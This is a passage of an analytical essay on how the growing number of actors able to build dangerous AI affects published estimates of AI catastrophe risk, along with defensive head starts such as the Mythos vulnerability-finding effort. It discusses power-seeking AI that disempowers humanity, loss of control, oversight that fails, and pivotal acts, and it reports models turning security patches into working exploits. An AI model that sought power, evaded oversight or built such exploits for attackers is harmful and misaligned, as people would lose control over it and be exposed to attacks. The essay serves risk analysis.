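Uncertainty about h has a similar effect. Suppose h is equally likely to be zero for every actor or 0.2% a year for every actor. The average is still 0.1%, but if the number of actors starts at five and doubles every year, the chance of surviving ten years is about 50% instead of 0.6%. Nearly all of that 50% comes from the case where h is zero. Uncertainty that applies to all actors at once therefore raises the chance of survival. Sotos claims that any spread in P around its average lowers it, which is true when some actors are known to be more dangerous than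 others, but not here. Even someone whose best guess for h is 0.1% should therefore not read the 0.6% as a forecast.

### Are later actors less dangerous?

An actor who reaches a fixed threshold late may face a better-prepared world. For example, the electricity grid operator may by then have repaired the weakness that allowed the first attack. This would lower the hazard from later actors, but the formula holds only if the hazard from earlier actors falls too.

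Suppose that the number of actors doubles each year and that each newcomer is a third as dangerous as one who arrived the year before, but that nobody becomes safer after arriving. The original five still contribute a hazard of 0.5% a year. The newcomers' combined contribution rises towards another 0.5%, so the total levels off near 1% a year. Stronger defences would avoid this problem because they reduce the danger from everybody, including the original five, but a safety standard that applies only to new models would not.

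### Misuse and loss of control

A single value of h also doesn't distinguish people who misuse an obedient system from people who lose control of a disobedient one. For misuse, the hazard is close to zero for nearly everyone and very high for a few, so the number of people with access matters most. For loss of control, the hazard depends more on the system and on how carefully people run it, but the harm can still reach everyone. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that a state that loses control of its AI while racing for superiority endangers all the others.

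The risks from accidents and deliberate misuse can be calculated separately and then added. If five developers each have a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of their AI systems, and 10,000 users each have a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing a catastrophe on purpose, the developers contribute 0.5% a year and the users 1%. A perfect method for making AI systems obey their operators would remove the developers' share but leave the users' share unchanged, or even increase it.

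Loss of control may also resemble a series of step risks, where most of the danger comes when each actor first runs a sufficiently capable system. The total risk then depends much more on how many actors run such systems than on how long they run them. If each new actor brings a 1% chance of catastrophe, society has a 95% chance of surviving five of them and a 26% chance of surviving 135. This danger ends if no new actors start running such systems, whereas a yearly hazard continues until the existing actors become safe.

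### When a threshold stops being dangerous

A capability may also lose its power to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, and closing when protection becomes good enough and cheap enough. After it closes, the number of actors with the capability no longer matters.

When the number of actors is growing, a defence that arrives three years late can be worth far less than the same defence on time. With five actors at first, doubling in number each year, and a constant hazard of 0.1% per actor per year, society has a 93% chance of surviving if the vulnerability closes after four years. The chance falls to 53% if closing it takes seven years and 0.6% if it takes ten.

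Sotos gives two reasons to be cautious about relying on this. First, once a defence is invented, people still have to manufacture it, distribute it and decide to use it in time. Second, a new danger may appear as the old one ends. If there were a million possible biological attacks, and each took a year to defend against, civilisation could remain exposed for a million years even though every defence worked. The equivalent for AI would be a series of rising thresholds, each dangerous for only a few years but overlapping with the next.

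## Do published risk decompositions account for the growth?

An argument for AI catastrophe can account for a growing number of actors by including the number as a separate quantity, or by relying on whoever sets the probabilities to consider it. To tell which, it helps to ask how many actors the argument assumes, whether that number changes over time, and whether society must correct dangerous systems once or continually.

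### Six premises with one deadline

Carlsmith gives a probability to each of his six premises about AI systems that can make plans, understand what power would let them do, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. All six premises have to come true by 2070, and he multiplies their probabilities as in the toy example.

| Premise | Probability |
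|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
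| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The six premises in Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" together give about a 5% probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He sets misuse aside, so growth in the number of malicious users would not affect either figure.

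Correction matters most in premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith doubts premise 4 partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to respond. Premise 5 is about whether people can still stop the problem after it has caused a trillion dollars in damage.

None of Carlsmith's premises includes the number of actors, although he discusses it at length in section 5.3.2. He expects that once some actors can build these systems, more will gain the ability unless somebody prevents it. Having more actors makes it more likely that some will be overconfident, reckless or beyond the reach of the law. This would matter less if safe systems were easy for everyone to build, because then even careless actors would usually build safe ones.

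Carlsmith also expects that actors who spend less on safety may advance faster. Their rivals might then cut back on safety to keep up, or, if they refused, the least careful actors could end up with the most powerful systems. In the earlier hazard formula, more actors could therefore raise the hazard from each one, so the total hazard would grow faster than the number of actors.

In section 6.4, Carlsmith requires that people keep the problem from coming back. To do that, they will probably have to deal with at least one of its underlying causes: the difficulty of making the systems safe, the strong incentives to use them anyway, and the number of actors in a position to take the risk. Dealing with one might be enough, because if a safety method were so cheap and reliable that everybody used it, the number of actors could keep growing without much added danger.

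Carlsmith's discussion therefore covers both the growth in actors and the need for lasting correction, but the six premises mention neither.

### Does the deadline already include the growth?

Perhaps the premises don't need to mention the growth. Premise 4 requires only that "some" systems seek power, and it covers their combined damage. A probability for 2070 should therefore already cover an actor who first builds such a system in 2069. Carlsmith allowed for this informally when he explained his 65% for premise 4 by citing the many actors in the world, their differing levels of caution and his pessimism about international coordination.

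Carlsmith's numbers are hard to reuse for a date later than 2070, because he warns that a later date would raise them but doesn't say by how much. His argument doesn't depend on that year, which he chose mainly because many readers or their children can expect to be alive then.

Suppose a reader in 2026 expects powerful systems sooner than Carlsmith did and raises premise 1 from 65% to 95%. The total risk then rises from about 5% to 7.5%. But if the first such systems appear in 2030 instead of 2060, other actors have 40 years instead of ten to build their own before the 2070 deadline. Premises 4 and 5 should therefore rise too, but the list includes no reminder to change them. Someone who kept the same probabilities but moved the deadline to 2035 would make the opposite mistake and overstate the risk.

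If the growth affected only premises 4 and 5, and made both certain, the total would rise to about 20%, just under four times the original figure. The remaining doubt is about whether anyone builds such systems and how hard they are to make safe. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, so the number of actors is not the largest source of uncertainty. But it makes the original figures predictably too low, and the error grows as the deadline moves later.

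People do reuse the premises without the discussion around them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates all six, including the 2070 deadline, to challenge them. Thorstad can reasonably leave out the number of actors because the objection concerns what AI systems would want rather than who builds them. Thorstad holds that the argument needs a wide range of intelligent systems to seek power to a catastrophic degree, and that the known examples fall far short. In one, a program trained to open chests in a game learned to collect keys instead.

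With enough actors, however, a weaker claim would suffice. If one actor in a thousand built a system that sought power to that degree, the chance that at least one such actor was present would be 0.5% in a group of five and 86% in a group of 2,000. Such a system might still fail, since everyone else's systems could help resist it. But the reply that most AI systems would never seek that much power is much more reassuring about five actors than about 2,000.

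### Yudkowsky's two-year forecast

*AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on MIRI's website, lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. The growing number of actors is central to its argument. Point 4 predicts that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. The essay does not give probabilities for separate premises.

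Yudkowsky argues that weaker and weaker actors can do what only the leader could do before, because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. He concludes that if all the powerful actors refuse to build a dangerous system, they only delay the day when a weaker one builds it, unless progress in both chips and software stops completely worldwide. In point 5, he adds that building a weak and harmless system, which he compares to a sponge, doesn't solve the problem, because somebody else will later build a stronger one.

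The essay also says that people must get the first dangerously capable system right on the first try. Each new actor who builds such a system has a first try too, so one correction is not enough. The leader's success does not protect anyone from a failure by the other five, which is why Yudkowsky thinks that whoever succeeds first must use the system to stop everybody else.

For ordinary capabilities, the essay's two-year forecast was, if anything, too slow. Going from one actor to six in two years is growth of about 2.4-fold a year, while the number of developers that had trained a model on GPT-4's scale roughly tripled each year. The essay also mentions shorter delays, with a rival laboratory catching up after six months and an open-source group after a year. Open-source developers have recently been faster than the essay's one-year delay, with open-weight models trailing closed ones by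 roughly four to ten months.

The forecast was about the ability to destroy the world, though, and nobody has measured how fast that would spread. It could spread more slowly than test scores suggest, because a laboratory with such a system might keep it secret, leaving rivals with no published method to copy and no outputs to train on. The system might also speed up its owner's research and lengthen the lead. But a thief who copied the weights would catch up immediately. The measured lags are good evidence of how quickly developers match capabilities they can see and buy, but much weaker evidence of how quickly they would match one its owner hides.

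### Does restraint only delay the danger?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how to quantify Yudkowsky's claim that restraint only buys time. In the model, one country is six months behind another and improves partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months rather than six.

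If both countries pause, each must worry that the other will secretly restart. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could move faster the later it began. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. This leaves each country less time to notice and respond, so deterring cheating requires more and more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after about 19 months.

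Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario rather than from measurements, so the exact dates mean little. The result supports Yudkowsky's view that a pause becomes harder to keep as chips accumulate, even with only two actors. It doesn't support the stronger claim that only a complete halt in chips and software could change the outcome, because halving the cost of monitoring in the same example extends the pause to almost 32 months.

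### Surviving for thousands of years

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI for a few thousand years, whereas the usual approach is to list what must go wrong.

| Survival story | What protects humanity | Whom or what it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity | Everybody, without any effort |
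| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI powerful enough | Every country and every developer |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have no goals that lead them to destroy humanity | Every powerful system, including later ones |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any system that has such goals | Every powerful system that alignment has failed to make safe |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their four chances of failure. That probability is 6.25% if each story has a 50% chance of success given that the earlier ones failed, and about 66% if each has a 10% chance.

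If a technical plateau prevents everyone from reaching the dangerous threshold at any price, neither the number of actors nor falling prices matter. But this requires a scientific barrier. High prices alone would not be enough, even if they exclude everyone today, because they could fall.

A cultural plateau requires the whole world to agree on a ban and keep it for thousands of years, even though any country or company could gain by breaking it. Cappelen and colleagues find some encouragement in how people reacted to past disasters. For example, the Hindenburg crash ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in the United States. They concede that none of these reactions has yet lasted close to a thousand years.

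Alignment has a similar problem with later systems, because one harmless system does not protect anyone from the next. If a laboratory built a powerful AI system that left Earth without harming anybody, laboratories would go back to work on one they could use, and that one might be dangerous.

Oversight comes closest to a requirement that all actors must keep meeting. Small risks add up across many AI systems in different places, unless the systems all fail together. Cappelen and colleagues also expect safety methods to fall behind from time to time as AI gains new abilities. Even if safety is ahead in most years, the periods when it is behind could eventually be fatal.

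Their 50% for oversight is demanding over such a long period. For humanity to have an even chance of surviving 3,000 years at a constant hazard, the chance of catastrophe from all actors together could be at most about one in 4,300 a year. If 200 actors shared that hazard equally, each could contribute only about one in 870,000 a year.

Cappelen and colleagues give no number of actors, however. In their account, the danger grows because the systems become more capable, while this question concerns a fixed capability that more actors can reach. One ban they consider would allow today's AI systems but forbid anything more powerful. Even under that ban, the number of actors able to build or run the permitted systems could keep growing.

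Their method could still account for this growth by lowering the chances of success. If more actors reduced the chances of a cultural plateau and of successful oversight from 50% to 25% each, the probability of destruction would rise from 6.25% to about 14%.

### What the critics said about the long run

In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend the choice of such a long period. Rory Svarc had argued that AI systems might have goals that conflict with ours without destroying us, just as countries with conflicting goals don't inevitably destroy one another. They answer that countries deter each other because their power is comparable, and that deterrence might not work between humans and much more powerful AI systems. They add that over thousands of years, countries could well cause human extinction too.

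That second answer defends their case but also weakens it, because many recurring dangers become likely over thousands of years, with or without AI. Cappelen and colleagues say that their challenges also apply to shorter periods, but the argument that small risks add up is much weaker over those periods. At a risk of one in 4,300 a year, the chance of catastrophe within 30 years is only 0.7%. For the risk to be frightening within a few decades, the annual hazard must either start much higher or grow, and a rising number of actors is one way it could grow.

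Another critic, Kate Vredenburgh, points out that if the risk builds up gradually, no single year of AI development would look dangerous enough to stop. The same is true of actors, because no single newcomer adds much to the total risk. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the risk must still cross any given limit at some point, and that each year of development makes AI harder to give up later. They admit that it may be hard to tell in practice when the risk has crossed the limit.

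Leonard Dung argued that the four survival stories overestimate the risk because they omit the possibility that, if there are many superhuman AI systems, the safe ones might restrain the dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add this as a fifth story. They expect the outcome to depend on whether the systems bargain or fight, whether destroying humanity is easy even when other systems defend it, and whether safety measures make the safe systems weaker. A count of actors is therefore not enough to determine the risk, since some new actors may make humanity safer by defending it.

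### Small groups without a number

AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, last updated in June 2024, has 11 entries. Two of them depend directly on who can use AI. One resembles Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, with AI as the technology that gives small groups great destructive power. The other starts from the fact that large projects have always needed many people, which makes it hard to carry out a plan most people would refuse to join or try to stop. If AI can do the work instead, a very small group could attempt to destroy humanity.

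Neither entry estimates how many such groups there are or how fast their number grows. AI Impacts lists one main objection to the second argument, which is that it identifies an effect without saying how strong it is. Answering that objection depends partly on knowing the number of groups. Both arguments would also be more persuasive if they included the falling cost of AI, because falling costs would increase the number of groups able to try every year, even if human nature and the abilities of the best AI systems stayed the same.

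### A fixed number of laboratories

Some newer work does include the number of actors in its equations. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several laboratories racing through a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of leading the market but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all the laboratories. Each laboratory therefore takes account of only part of the danger its speed creates.

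In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The risk levels off because by then each laboratory is already using as much of its computing power for research as the model allows. Gan assumed the 75% figure, taking it from a published scenario, so the useful result is how the risk changes with the number of laboratories rather than how high it is.

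The risk rises because more rivals make each laboratory race harder, an effect Carlsmith described in words. Gan's main version divides a given total hazard among the laboratories, so it leaves out the simpler effect that each extra laboratory is another place where something could go wrong. In another version, each laboratory keeps its own hazard as others join, and the overall risk also rises with each addition from one laboratory to five.

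Gan compares different numbers of laboratories but keeps the number fixed during each takeoff. That matters little in a short takeoff, but one of Gan's main results is that the takeoff should be long. In the model, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months. A common rule that is best for the laboratories as a group would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If the number of capable laboratories doubled every year from three, there would be eight or nine after 18 months and about 160 after 69. A rule that covered only the first three would give the others time to become capable. Gan's rule binds every laboratory, but the model has no newcomers for it to cover.

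The fixed number of laboratories also affects Gan's finding about openness. If every laboratory published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead by going faster, and all would slow to the pace the common rule sets. In the model, publication has this benefit and never creates another laboratory. Gan acknowledges that published findings would also reach foreign rivals and that the model leaves this out. The omission is serious for open-weight models because each release adds so many actors.

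Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, for example because an advanced system that is still under control helps make its successors safe. On that assumption, correction has to work for a few years at most. Like other arguments that treat AI as a step risk, this one holds only if the protection extends to systems that other people build later.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) let conditions change over time but do not count actors separately. They define a capability–control gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop them. They stress that neither term has an agreed unit, so the equation is a way of organising questions rather than a calculation, and they do not estimate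 a probability of extinction.

Because the gap can change at any time, control that is good enough this year may not be next year. But a single figure for society's combined control could hide the problem that a growing number of actors creates. In the electricity-grid example, 199 of the 200 organisations ran their model safely, so average control was excellent, but the grid still went down. The gap would describe this kind of risk better if it were calculated from the least controlled actor rather than the combined total.

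### How the arguments compare

| Argument | How many actors? | Does the number change? | Must correction continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | No number in the premises | It grows in the discussion, but is not in the premises | Yes in the discussion; the premises only set a 2070 deadline |
| Yudkowsky | Six within two years | Yes | Yes, unless somebody stops all later actors |
| Cappelen and colleagues | No number | No, only AI's capability grows | Yes, for thousands of years |
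| AI Impacts (two entries) | Small groups, without a number | No | Not discussed |
| Gan, laboratories | Usually three | No | Only until the takeoff ends |
| Gan, countries | Two | No | Yes, with more monitoring over time |
| Sienicki and Sienicki (the gap) | No separate number | Capability and control change instead | Yes |

Yudkowsky's is the only AI risk argument here that includes a growing number of actors, and it doesn't turn that growth into a probability. Carlsmith, Cappelen and colleagues, and Gan's model of laboratories all produce probabilities, but none includes the growth as a separate quantity. Sotos's model of engineered germs shows that a calculation can include such growth and still produce a probability.

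### One premise, rewritten

Carlsmith's fifth premise would need only a few more details. With invented figures for the starting date and the number of actors, it could read:

> At the start of 2031, five actors can run such systems, and the number doubles every year. By the end of 2040, uncorrected power-seeking by these actors' systems will have permanently disempowered almost all of humanity.

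Suppose one person gives this Carlsmith's original probability of 40%. If failures are independent, any one failure is enough to cause the catastrophe, and each actor's risk stays constant, each actor has about a one-in-10,000 chance of causing it in a given year. Another person might also say 40% but expect only five actors throughout, which would put each actor's chance at about 1% a year. The two people would give the same probability for 2040 but different probabilities for any other date.

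| Deadline | If there are always five actors | If the number doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2035 | 23% | 1.5% |
| End of 2040 | 40% | 40% |
| End of 2043 | 49% | 98% |

The numbers in the last column would rise less steeply if each actor became safer over time or if many of the failures had a shared cause. But a probability for one date is little use for estimating the risk at another without an estimate of how many actors there will be. That estimate is also easier to check than the chance of a catastrophe. If there were 40 capable actors in 2033 instead of the 20 that the rewritten premise implies, that would be a reason to raise the 40% even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

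## Can the leading actors protect against the later ones?

The growing number of actors would matter much less if the first few could protect everyone from the rest. This possibility is the best argument for concentrating on the leading developers. They usually reach dangerous capabilities first, and they still have the strongest systems when others reach those capabilities. If they use the time in between to build defences, society has to correct only a handful of known companies, and the defences protect against later actors.

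### Why leaders usually get there first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the reasoning behind this argument, starting with an example of how quickly costs can fall. Training a program to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising what is in a photograph, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

A fall like this has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so an actor who still spends $1,000 can train a better program than before. In a longer version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) express both effects in one equation, p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h turns an investment of i dollars into a number of computing operations and f_a turns those operations into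 performance, p. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a for every actor, including the leader.

Suppose a dangerous capability would cost $1 billion to train today, and the cost falls tenfold every year. A large investor with $100 million to spend reaches it after one year, a company with $1 million after three years, and a hobbyist with $1,000 after six. By the time the company reaches it, the investor has had two years to prepare. The investor's $100 million now buys a hundred times as much training as the capability requires, so the investor has a much stronger model to defend with.

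Pilz and colleagues assume at first that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage. Leading companies have raised their budgets faster than others and keep many of their best methods secret, and some design their own chips. The third overstates that advantage, because later actors can get the capability at almost no cost by using an openly released model or stealing one.

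However, the leaders will not always be the first to develop a dangerous ability or to notice it. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, over a thousand times less than GPT-3. Similar tools might help somebody design a biological weapon, and a small laboratory could afford to train one. A leader can also fail to notice a dangerous ability in its own model until the public, including people who want to misuse it, has access.

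### Defending with a stronger model

Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could offer security tools that detect attacks by weaker models and respond automatically. Even if an attacker's model were just as good, the leader could run far more copies. How well this works depends partly on the attacker, because the leader's model will be much better than anything an individual can train, but perhaps only slightly better than that of an authoritarian state or a large, irresponsible company.

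Protection also depends on whether anybody pays for the defence and allows it to operate. Developers may have little commercial reason to build it, so governments might have to commission it. A system that stops cyberattacks may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act before a human has looked at the problem. A system that protects people from AI-driven manipulation may need to read their private messages.

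The main exception is capabilities that favour attack. Even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Pilz and colleagues accept that defence may not be feasible in such cases, however far ahead the leading actors are, and that governments may have to stop the capability from spreading.

### Does the lead last?

A lead is less useful for defence if it shrinks. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the richest company cannot now build one much better than everyone else's. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that something similar will happen to language models. They call models trained or run on small budgets "meek".

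The argument uses a standard formula for how a model's prediction error, L, falls as training compute, C, increases: L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7. In this formula, the error never falls below 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the error above that floor, so the improvements get smaller.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who spends $1,000 every year with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Chips and methods improve at the same rate for both. The formula then gives the following gaps.

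| Years after the start | Leader's yearly budget | Gap in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 |

The gap between the leader and the meek developer is widest after a little more than three years. By year 15, the leader spends almost 200 million times as much as the meek developer but has hardly any advantage. With an older version of the formula, the gap peaks after about ten years and then also shrinks.

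If this is right, leaders cannot rely on having a much better model than the actors they are defending against. But a small gap in prediction error may still matter a lot. If one model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, the first completes a 20-step task 12% of the time and the second 1%. Gundlach and colleagues find that leaders keep their advantage for longer on tasks with more steps. They also concede that the leader might keep extending its lead in contests, where each side looks for situations that the other has not learned to handle. Cyberattack and cyberdefence are such a contest.

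The formula also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to models that learn from artificial data or practice tasks, which is a serious limitation in 2026. For example, much of the training that made GLM-5.3 better than GLM-5.2 was reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence from real models was also mixed. The best models at a fixed, low price had moved much closer to the best models overall, but the gap between the best models of a fixed size and the best overall seemed to be constant or growing.

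The meek-models argument is a good reason not to count on a permanent lead, but it doesn't show that the leaders will lose theirs soon. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when leaders are far ahead a "governance window". During this period, rules can target a few companies, and those companies can work out safety procedures before everyone has similar models. But a small group can also use it to gather power that nobody else can match.

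### Best effort or weakest link?

Even a large and lasting lead protects everyone only if one actor's work is enough. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in 1983 that this depends on the kind of benefit being shared. If each landowner on a low-lying island builds a section of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's safety depends on the weakest link. For other shared benefits, only the best single effort counts. Scott Barrett applied this distinction to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). A country that deflected an asteroid would save every other country too, but health workers had to stop smallpox everywhere to eradicate it.

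In the electricity-grid example, 199 of 200 organisations ran a dangerous model safely. That was too few because safety was a weakest-link good, so it depended on the least careful organisation. One careful organisation would have been enough if safety were a best-effort good.

Correcting AI risk involves both kinds of work.

| Danger | What one leader can do for everybody | What others still have to do |
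|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Find a flaw in widely used software and write the repair | Install the repair in every organisation that uses the software |
| Biological weapons | Design a vaccine or treatment | Make and deliver it, and check every order for dangerous DNA |
| Loss of control | Discover how to make powerful AI systems safe | Use the method in every such system, or stop the systems that lack it |

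Cyberattack is the most favourable of these cases for the leaders. An organisation that patches a flaw is protected from attacks on that flaw even if its neighbours are not, so the total damage depends on how many organisations are slow to patch. Cyber defence becomes a weakest-link problem only when one successful attack would be catastrophic.

A single release of a contagious germ could reach everybody. Preventing it is a weakest-link problem, because an attacker can look for the one company that makes DNA to order without checking what it is making. A vaccine is closer to a best-effort good, but it comes after the outbreak has begun unless scientists prepared it beforehand.

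Loss of control looks like the risk from later actors that leading actors are least able to protect against. A good safety method doesn't protect people from a developer who doesn't use it. Leading actors could protect people from such a developer only by stopping the dangerous system or by making the rest of the world able to withstand it.

### Time to prepare

Leading actors that cannot defend everyone can still warn them. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes the time between a capability appearing in the best models and becoming widely available as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more such preparation alongside limits on AI systems themselves.

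Some people have suggested to Toner that the best models could always defend against weaker ones, with GPT-6 protecting against attacks by GPT-5. Toner expects this to work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of the preparation. Much of the preparation doesn't require AI. Toner's examples include helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, planning how the economy would recover from a major attack, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains of flu.

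Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of a dangerous capability, and researchers can get better at predicting it. Suppose a capability becomes downloadable six months after it first appears, and defenders need two years to prepare. Attackers then have 18 months to use it before the defences are ready, and their number can grow during that period. If researchers predicted the capability a year before it appeared and defenders started work at once, that period would shrink to six months.

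The buffer could also be much too short. Toner warns that several new threats might arrive together, or that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no buffer, because attackers would already have the models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are more hopeful about adaptation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay from November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also think resilience is the protection against AI risk that society neglects most. Their view is reassuring about misuse only if attackers also change slowly. A critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* thinks they don't, because a ransomware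 gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

### The Mythos head start

Anthropic tried to create such a buffer in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. The slow part was now checking the flaws, reporting them and getting somebody to repair them, rather than finding them.

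Some partners repaired their software very quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In a post that month, *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Mozilla wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers and small teams often maintain. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in early June that maintainers had received 1,596 of the flaws and fixed 97, or about 6%. Many of these reports were probably recent. The count also evidently leaves out some companies' fixes to their own products, since Mozilla alone had fixed far more than 97 flaws.

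The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low repair rate. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, criticised Anthropic for withholding details and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about Mythos, the head start was smaller than it seemed, because attackers could already have been using equally capable models.

Defenders did speed up. According to Epoch AI (2026), notable organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. A published flaw may still be unrepaired, and that month Anthropic decided to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them and delivering the repairs.

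By one measure, the head start lasted less than five months. In the summer, Epoch AI still judged that no open-weight model had reached the level of Mythos. Z.ai then gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, Axios reported, and published the weights at the end of August. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. But the lag was longer on Epoch AI's broader cyber index, so GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up.

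Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build attacks that worked on every version released between 17 September and 26 October, even though Firefox should have been among the best-prepared targets. The attacks on the latest versions also used a zero-day, a flaw that Mozilla did not yet know about. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although Ament and colleagues warn that a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

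Finding thousands of flaws early helps much less if the repairs reach users slowly. A published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it until users receive the update. A delay of some days was less dangerous when few attackers had the skill to do this quickly. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, and most organisations are slower, but GLM-5.3's fastest successful attempt took 12 hours.

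Nobody knows how much harm the head start prevented. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. The early repairs may have helped, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the release may also have helped defenders, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains more overall.

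The episode is good evidence that a leader can use its advantage to help others, and that the help works best when one organisation both finds the flaws and controls the updates. It also suggests that a buffer of about five months is too short for much of the world's software.

### When the danger is the AI itself

Cyberdefenders could trust Mythos to look for flaws because they could check what it found, but the leading actors may not be able to trust a system powerful enough to protect the world from other people's AI. Pilz and colleagues accept that models which are hard to control would also be hard to use for defence. Leaders who slow down to make their systems safe may also lose some of their lead. Even if they recognise that a model is uncontrollable and never use it, falling costs will eventually let somebody else build one like it. Toner limits the case for adaptation buffers to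 misuse because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

Holden Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) describes how cautious developers might still protect everyone. If they move too fast, their own systems may go wrong, and if they move too slowly, an incautious developer will get ahead of them. Karnofsky hopes these developers can build safe, powerful systems and then use them to contain other systems. The safe systems could repair security holes before a dangerous AI exploits them and make safety methods cheap enough for careless developers to adopt. They could also help people monitor risky projects and demonstrate the dangers convincingly.

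This plan assumes that the cautious developers are ahead, that they can tell whether their systems are safe, and that later dangerous systems will be too weak to overcome the defences.

In his essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky agrees that the first actors must stop the later ones but thinks that only a drastic intervention would work. In point 6 he calls this a "pivotal use" of AI, meaning a single, very large action that prevents anybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He offers it as a slight overestimate of the power needed and doesn't advocate doing it.

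In point 7, Yudkowsky argues that there is no "pivotal weak use", meaning a way for a weaker and safer system to stop every other developer. In his view, any system that could stop them all, including those who would resist, could also kill everybody, so its builders would need to have solved the safety problem already. A weaker system could help the public to reason better, which might be worthwhile, but that wouldn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

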